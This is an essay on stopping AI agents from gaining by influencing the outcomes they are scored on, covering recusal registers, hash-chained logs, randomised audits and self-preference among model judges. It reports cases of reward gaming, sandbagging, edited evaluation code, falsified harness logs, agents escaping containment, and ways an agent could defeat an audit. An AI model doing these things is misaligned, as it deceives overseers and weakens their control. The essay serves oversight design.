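Suppose the release agent is a Scaffold that queries the Predictor about each possible action and chooses the one with the lowest expected Brier loss. The Predictor truthfully gives the same chances as in the original example, 0.95 with help and 0.02 with sabotage, so the Scaffold chooses sabotage. The Predictor gains nothing from the sabotage, but its accuracy makes the sabotage more reliable. The guardrail would intervene only if the company had listed a failed release among the harms to prevent. A reviewer could find the fault by reading the code, which is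 much easier than finding a goal in a model's parameters, but the Scaffold still needs a recusal rule of its own.

LawZero also wants to use the Predictor to check the actions of other companies' agents. Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio about the project, describes this as its near-term use. If a developer trains an agent to get its actions past the Predictor, training will favour actions whose risks the Predictor underestimates, so risky actions will no longer coincide with the Predictor's errors only by chance. Bengio and colleagues exclude such adversarial questions from their theorem. *AI Safety* (2026) likewise treats the Predictor as one part of a larger system that also needs independent verification and operational controls.

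A developer also could not make the Predictor more capable by training it on the results of its own actions. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this would bring back the pressure they are trying to exclude.

### Cost and competition

Critics doubt that a system under this restriction could keep up with less restricted ones. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, which appears to address an earlier version of the proposal, argues that good science depends on actively seeking information, so laboratories that let their AI explore will stay ahead. It also argues that observations alone cannot establish causes. For example, if releases with more testers tend to ship late, the testers may be slowing the work, or managers may be sending testers to releases already in trouble. An agent could find out which by changing the number of testers.

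The Predictor's data can still include experiments that other people have run, and the Scaffold could run new ones and add the results to the next dataset. But the Predictor doesn't learn from its own successes and failures as it works. This is probably a big disadvantage in programming, where an agent can try something and quickly see whether it worked. It should matter less in forecasting, where models already learn from settled questions.

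LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) states that accuracy and safety do not trade off, because the training that makes the Predictor more accurate also penalises the errors it would need to make to cause harm. This is a reasonable argument about the Predictor by itself, but it does not show that the Predictor would be as useful as an agent or as cheap to build.

Bengio told 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit, that the approach only requires changing the training objective and how developers process the data. Those are large changes, because somebody has to label the whole dataset and the proposed Predictor does not start from an existing language model. Bengio and colleagues expect ordinary model designs and amounts of computing power to be enough, but they report no experiments. LawZero started in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, and Be Giant's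 *How to keep AI in check?* described the system as still under construction in November 2026.

The essay also warns that an honest answer can be dangerous. If asked how to cure cancer, the Predictor might describe a plan that includes building an AI agent to do it. The guardrail could withhold the plan if it detected the risk. Otherwise, whoever read the answer would decide whether to carry out the plan, and the Predictor would have no preference either way.

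Agents trained on outcomes also have drawbacks. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio pointed in September 2026 to recent incidents in which agents escaped their containment to cheat on assigned tasks and tried to avoid detection. A company that cannot trust its agents might pay for a Predictor to check them. The Predictor would have to be good enough at recognising dangerous actions, but it would not have to be able to do the agents' work.

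## Enforcing and auditing exclusions for AI agents

An agent built on the Predictor still needs a recusal rule, as does one trained on outcomes. For the release agent, the company could refuse to score its forecast of any release the agent can affect. To apply this rule, the company has to find out what the agent can affect and keep evidence that somebody else can check, so an instruction alone is not enough.

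### A register of influence

The company would start with a register of every way the agent could change a scored event or its record. Much of this information is already in the agent's permissions. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives the example of an agent that needs to email only one outside lawyer but whose settings let it email anyone. Records of the agent's past work would not show this wider access if the agent had never used it.

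| What the release agent might affect | Where the company can find out | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| The code | Access permissions | Does not score the forecast |
| The release log | Permissions, including those of any script the agent can run | Removes access, and does not score the forecast if it cannot |
| A manager's decision about staffing | List of people who see the forecast | Seals the forecast or does not score it |
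| A release that a copy of the agent is working on | Training and deployment records | Does not score the forecast |
| Tomorrow's temperature in Dallas | No known route | Scores the forecast |

An agent can influence outcomes that its permissions don't cover. For example, an engineer may change course after reading the agent's comments. Somebody therefore has to be responsible for the register and update it whenever the agent gets a new tool, and the agent must not be able to edit it. Companies already manage software permissions in roughly this way, but there seems to be no published example of a developer using such a list to decide what to score.

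### How much influence is too much

Almost everything an agent does has some effect on the company it works for, so the register needs a threshold. One way to set it is to calculate how much the influence could improve the agent's score. Suppose an agent can move an event's probability up or down by at most *d*, where *d* is no more than 0.5, and then forecasts honestly. Its expected Brier loss falls by at most

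*d*(1 − *d*).

If *d* is 0.01, the agent gains at most about 0.01. Luck usually changes the loss on a single forecast by far more, so the gain would be hard to detect in training, except perhaps over many thousands of episodes.

*d* is hard to estimate, so a simpler rule is safer for direct access. If the agent can write to the code or the log, the company excludes the release without estimating *d*, much as a judge steps aside for owning a single share in a party to the case. The threshold would then matter only for indirect influence, such as a remark in a meeting summary that a manager might read. This is a proposal, and experiments would be needed to determine how low the threshold should be.

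### Deciding before the work begins

Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has seen a model exploit an exclusion. The company trains its Composer model on how users respond to its work and can release an updated version as often as every five hours. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain that Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call (a faulty request to open a file or run a command, for example). Composer learned to make invalid calls on purpose when it was likely to fail a task, because doing so avoided the negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

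Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 for success, −1 for failure, and 0 for a task that is thrown out. A task with a 0.3 chance of success has an expected reward of −0.4, so the agent does better if it can get the task thrown out.

If access cancelled the score, the release agent could do something similar by asking for access to any release it found hard to forecast. The company should therefore decide which releases count before the agent sees them. If the agent later asks for and gets access to a scored release, the company could record a fixed loss of 0.25 for that forecast. An honest forecast never has a higher expected loss than that, so the agent could not expect to improve its score by asking. But the penalty would also discourage the agent from asking when it needed access, so a manager should be able to waive it.

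### Asking an agent to withdraw

A company could instead rely on the agent to declare its own conflicts. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) tested how some older models responded to a related request. Each agent had a routine task on a server whose login message told AI agents to disconnect. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini withdrew in all 20 trials, GPT-4o in 15 of 20 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 11 of 20. Llama 3.3 70B registered the message in only three trials and did not withdraw in any of them. In an even smaller test, GPT-4o went ahead four times out of five when its prompt said the owner had authorised the work.

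Agents that had already started work were harder to stop. Across six models, agents stopped in only 28 of 120 trials after receiving a message to stop. A program outside the model that ended the run as soon as the message appeared stopped all 120. Munirathinam acknowledges that this result follows from the program's design, so the test only confirmed that the program worked.

These tests concern access to systems, not reward, so they don't show whether an agent would give up a score. But a company doesn't need the agent's cooperation to withhold a score, because the company computes it. The scoring program can check the register and skip any listed release before it looks up the outcome.

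The agent must not be able to change the scoring program or the list. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that protects permissions this way. It keeps the keys and the policy off the machine that runs the agent, and a separate service decides whether to allow each tool call. Protecting rewards the same way would probably take only ordinary engineering, but it remains a proposal.

### A log with a second writer

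The company also needs a log of what it scored and what the agent did. Many systems protect such logs with a hash chain, in which each entry includes a short code computed from the previous entry, so changing an old entry breaks the chain. Someone with enough access could still rewrite the entire chain. *aiAuthZ* notes that this would be detectable only if another system held a copy of the latest code.

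A hash chain also cannot reveal an event that nobody recorded. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a logging system that stores some of its codes on a blockchain, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the logs of AI agents can be trusted. An agent runs inside a program called a harness, which carries out the model's tool calls and usually also writes the log. The researchers made one harness write a false log in 28 runs, leaving out a reply from the model in half of them and inventing a sentence in the other half. The harness's own hash-chain check passed all 28 logs. Another popular harness, unmodified, lost some of the model's tool calls in 19 of 28 runs. None of the 16 agent frameworks examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework itself.

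Their remedy is a second log, which a separate process writes by monitoring the harness's messages to the model and its actions on the computer. Comparing the two logs revealed 64 of 66 deliberate alterations, with no false alarms in 84 unaltered records. In another test, the harness falsely reported to both the model and the main log that a failing software test had passed. The second log revealed the false report in all 11 cases.

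This second log is a working research system, but it doesn't capture everything. For example, it records whether a program reported success or failure, but not everything the program printed. The service that hosts the company's code could provide a similar check on the release agent, because it would have its own record of any edit the agent made to the release log.

### Claims that an auditor can test

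A company might say that it never scores its agent on releases the agent can affect. An auditor could not test that claim without knowing which version of the rule it refers to and which records to check it against. Zhao proposes that a company settle four things before anyone judges the claim: the policy and its version, the actions and period the claim covers, the records and who writes them, and the rule for deciding whether the claim holds.

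For the release agent, the claim might cover every forecast scored in March under version 3 of the exclusion rule. The security team would keep the register, the code-hosting service would record access and edits, and the training server would record every score. One scored forecast of a release that the agent could edit would contradict the claim. Supporting the claim would require complete records of scores and access. If the hosting service had lost a week of records and the remaining records didn't contradict the claim, the auditor should call it undecidable and name the missing records.

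A waiver for the release agent should be kept on a server that the agent cannot write to, and should name the exact release and the access it covers. In a similar case that Zhao invented for teaching, a user confirms an email in the agent's own chat window. The confirmation does not count, because the firm's policy requires approval on its authorisation server and the server has none.

Standards for such records are still in draft. One draft standard for agent identity requires tamper-evident logs, but its minimum fields leave out details such as an email's recipient. A log with only those fields might record that the release agent edited a file but not which file.

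### What an auditor can learn from the logs

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects cases of agent behaviour that was visible in logs but not in final scores. Some agents altered the evaluation code so that it reported success. Others found the answer in a later version of the code they were supposed to fix. One case involved deliberate failure, which looks like ordinary failure in a table of scores. OpenAI's o3 model reasoned that it would be penalised for doing too well on physics questions and should get them wrong.

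An auditor needs only a few confirmed cases to establish that the release agent edits the release log, so the search should flag anything suspicious for a person to check. Neglect is much harder to establish. The auditor may see in the log that the agent left a failing test alone, but a busy engineer might have done the same. The auditor could compare how often the agent neglects tests after forecasting failure and after forecasting success. Even a large difference would be ambiguous, because the agent may have forecast failure for the releases that were already in the worst state.

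Logs can also expose faults in the scoring. Kirgis and colleagues found errors or ambiguities in 25 of the 50 tasks in a test where agents handle airline customers. After they removed those tasks, the average rate at which agents succeeded in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. An auditor of the release agent might similarly find that the log counts test versions as releases.

People and models are poor at detecting false logs. Dai, Yang and colleagues gave logs to three AI readers, which correctly identified the software fault in 74% to 91% of runs. But when the researchers altered one detail of a log, one reader flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the originals, and another flagged 85% of the altered logs and 42% of the originals. Groups of three people, deciding by majority, flagged 37% of the altered logs and 10% of the originals. An auditor should therefore compare a log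 with an independent record before relying on it.

Reading logs is also expensive, and developers worry that sharing them could reveal trade secrets or private data. Kirgis and colleagues suggest removing sensitive details and giving independent evaluators restricted access.

### A randomised audit

A company can test for neglect without judging individual decisions. It withholds the forecasting score in a random half of episodes and tells the agent before each one whether its forecast will count. It keeps everything else the same, including any bonus for shipping, and compares how often releases ship on time between the two halves. A difference too large to be luck would show that the stake, or being told about it, changed the outcome.

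The number of episodes needed in each group is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of releases that ship on time in the two groups. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance, or power, of detecting a real difference. If 60% ship on time with the stake and 70% without it, the company needs about 350 episodes per group.

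Detecting a fall from 70% to 40% would take only about 40 episodes per group, but detecting a fall from 70% to 69% would take about 33,000. Few companies have even 700 comparable releases, so most would probably have to study smaller events, such as whether a build passes its tests by the end of the day.

The overall average can also hide an effect. Suppose half the releases start with a 0.3 chance of shipping on time and half with a 0.7 chance, and the stake leads the agent to make them more predictable by moving these chances to 0.2 and 0.8. Half of all releases would still ship on time, so the audit would find no effect. To detect it, the company could get an outside forecast of each release before the random draw, then compare the groups separately for likely and unlikely releases. That would take about 290 releases of each kind in each group.

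### How an agent could defeat the comparison

An agent that expects the audit can sabotage the same releases whether or not its forecast counts. It still improves its score in the scored episodes and loses nothing in the others, and releases ship equally often in both groups. The agent could also behave well in both groups until the audit ends.

An agent that cares about other episodes still has a stake when its current forecast is not scored. It might delay an unscored release to make the next, scored release easier to forecast. Or it might not believe that the episode is unscored, especially if the company has trained on supposedly unscored episodes before.

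An agent that can recognise a training environment might also recognise an audit. Federico Cassano, who led research on Cursor's Composer 2, said in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model sometimes recognises a fake environment and tries tricks there to earn more reward.

The audit can also miss sabotage even when the agent isn't deceptive, because an agent that neglects marginal tests out of habit will neglect them in both groups. A difference between the groups is therefore good evidence of a problem, but finding no difference is only weak evidence that the agent is safe.

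The company could add a third group of releases, chosen at random and handled by people or by an unrelated agent with no forecasting score. If 70% of those releases ship on time, compared with 60% in both of the release agent's groups, the gap suggests a problem, although the release agent may just be less skilled. To detect habits learned from reward, the company could train some models with the forecasting score and others without it, then compare their work. This is expensive because each training run counts as only one observation, no matter how many episodes the company collects from each model.

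### Copies and related models

Even if the release agent isn't scored, it still has a stake in the release if a copy of the same model is scored on forecasting the outcome. Ordinary training would not directly reward the release agent for sabotage, because the reward goes to the copy's forecast. But if the company chooses between versions of the model by their total score, it might keep a version in which one copy sabotages releases and another predicts that they will fail. The register should therefore treat each copy's stake and access as belonging to all of them, just as recusal law treats a spouse's shares as the judge's own.

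Related models are also a concern when one judges another's work, such as by reading its logs. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from doctors and rank all the answers without knowing who wrote them. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other models ranked them. The difference averaged 1.22 places out of eight and ranged from 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Showing the judges who wrote each answer reduced the bias by only 0.09 places, so hiding names offers little protection.

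This kind of bias can extend to other models in the same family. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested four families of open models and never let a judge rate its own output. Judges still gave answers from their own family 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support than judges from other families gave them. Familiarity may explain much of this, since judges could predict text from their own family more easily. Accounting for predictability reduced the estimated effect by 61%.

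*Preference Leakage* (2025) tested judges on models that had learned from another model's text. It suggests that the bias depends on how closely the judge is related to the model that wrote the text. The bias averaged 19.3% in one test where that model was a descendant of the judge, 8.9% where the two came from the same series, and 2.8% where they came from different series.

Other studies have found less bias. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a judge may prefer its own answers because they really are better, though Ansari's and Awuni's teams reduced this problem by comparing how different judges rated the same answers. *Play Favorites* (2025) found family bias in GPT and Claude judges but not in Llama or Mistral judges. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed an experiment in which five older models chose between descriptions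 written by people and by models. The five generally preferred model-written text, but their extra preference for their own was only 1.9 percentage points and could easily have been due to chance. The analysis had a 97% probability of detecting an extra preference of five points.

The studies measured preferences between pieces of text, so they don't show that a model would overlook sabotage by a related model. But choosing an auditor from another family takes little effort. A sensible rule would always treat a model's copies and descendants as connected parties, and would treat other models in its family the same way unless tests showed no bias.

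### The cost of excluding too much

An agent that is never rewarded for outcomes it affects cannot learn from those outcomes how to improve them. Composer's rewards come from how users respond to its work, so it influences almost everything it is trained on. In a test on users, this training increased the share of edits that stayed in the code by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. A ban on rewarding any outcome the agent can influence would have prevented these gains.

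The exclusion should therefore remove the release agent's accuracy score but keep any reward for shipping. The agent could still earn that reward by faking the release log, so the company needs an independent record of releases even when it does not score the forecast.

A badly placed exclusion can also teach an agent to avoid work. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made. Because it could not lose reward for code it had not written, the model learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Jackson and colleagues report that its editing rate would have fallen steeply if Cursor had not noticed and changed the reward.

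Managers can also get less accurate forecasts, because the release agent isn't trained to judge its own work. Suppose it gives its releases a 0.9 chance of shipping on time, but only 70% do. Its expected loss is 0.25, compared with 0.21 for a forecast of 0.7, and training doesn't correct the error. The company can still measure the error and tell managers to read the agent's 0.9 as 0.7. It should not use the same measurements to choose between versions of the agent, because that would again give the agent a stake in the outcome.

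*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) suggests a useful order for such decisions, based on the duties of people who act on others' behalf. These people should eliminate a conflict of interest if they can, otherwise keep it from affecting their judgement, and stop the activity if they can do neither. The company would start by dropping the accuracy score. If it needed that score, it could add a shipping bonus large enough that the agent would gain nothing from sabotage. It would take the agent off the release only if neither measure would work.

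### Who decides and who inspects

If the company buys its release agent from an AI developer, neither can complete the register alone, because the developer knows which events it scores and the company knows what the agent can reach inside the company's systems. The developer benefits when its agent scores well, so it should not approve its own waivers. The company is better placed to approve them, because it controls access to the code and would suffer most of the harm from a failed release.

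Zhao advises buyers to ask who writes each record and whether they, or an auditor they appoint, can obtain it. An outside auditor could then compare the developer's scoring records with the customer's access records. A regulator would struggle to review every release, but it could inspect a sample of these records if it required developers to keep them.

No law seems to require developers to exclude an agent from scoring on events it can influence. The closest rule is Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, which covers high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on the market. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, developers of these systems must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that "possibly biased outputs" will influence future inputs. The rule takes effect on 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in one annex of the Act and on 2 August 2028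 for products covered by another, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*.

Article 12 of the Act, which applies from the same dates, requires that high-risk systems be able to record events automatically. Zhao points out that it doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim. The Act also calls for providers to monitor their systems after release, partly because systems that keep learning may develop new risks.

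A release agent may not count as high-risk. Even if it did, it is unclear whether the rule on biased outputs would apply, because a forecast of 0.02 for a release the agent had sabotaged would be accurate. For now, a customer that wants an exclusion would probably have to write it into the contract, along with a right to inspect the scoring records.
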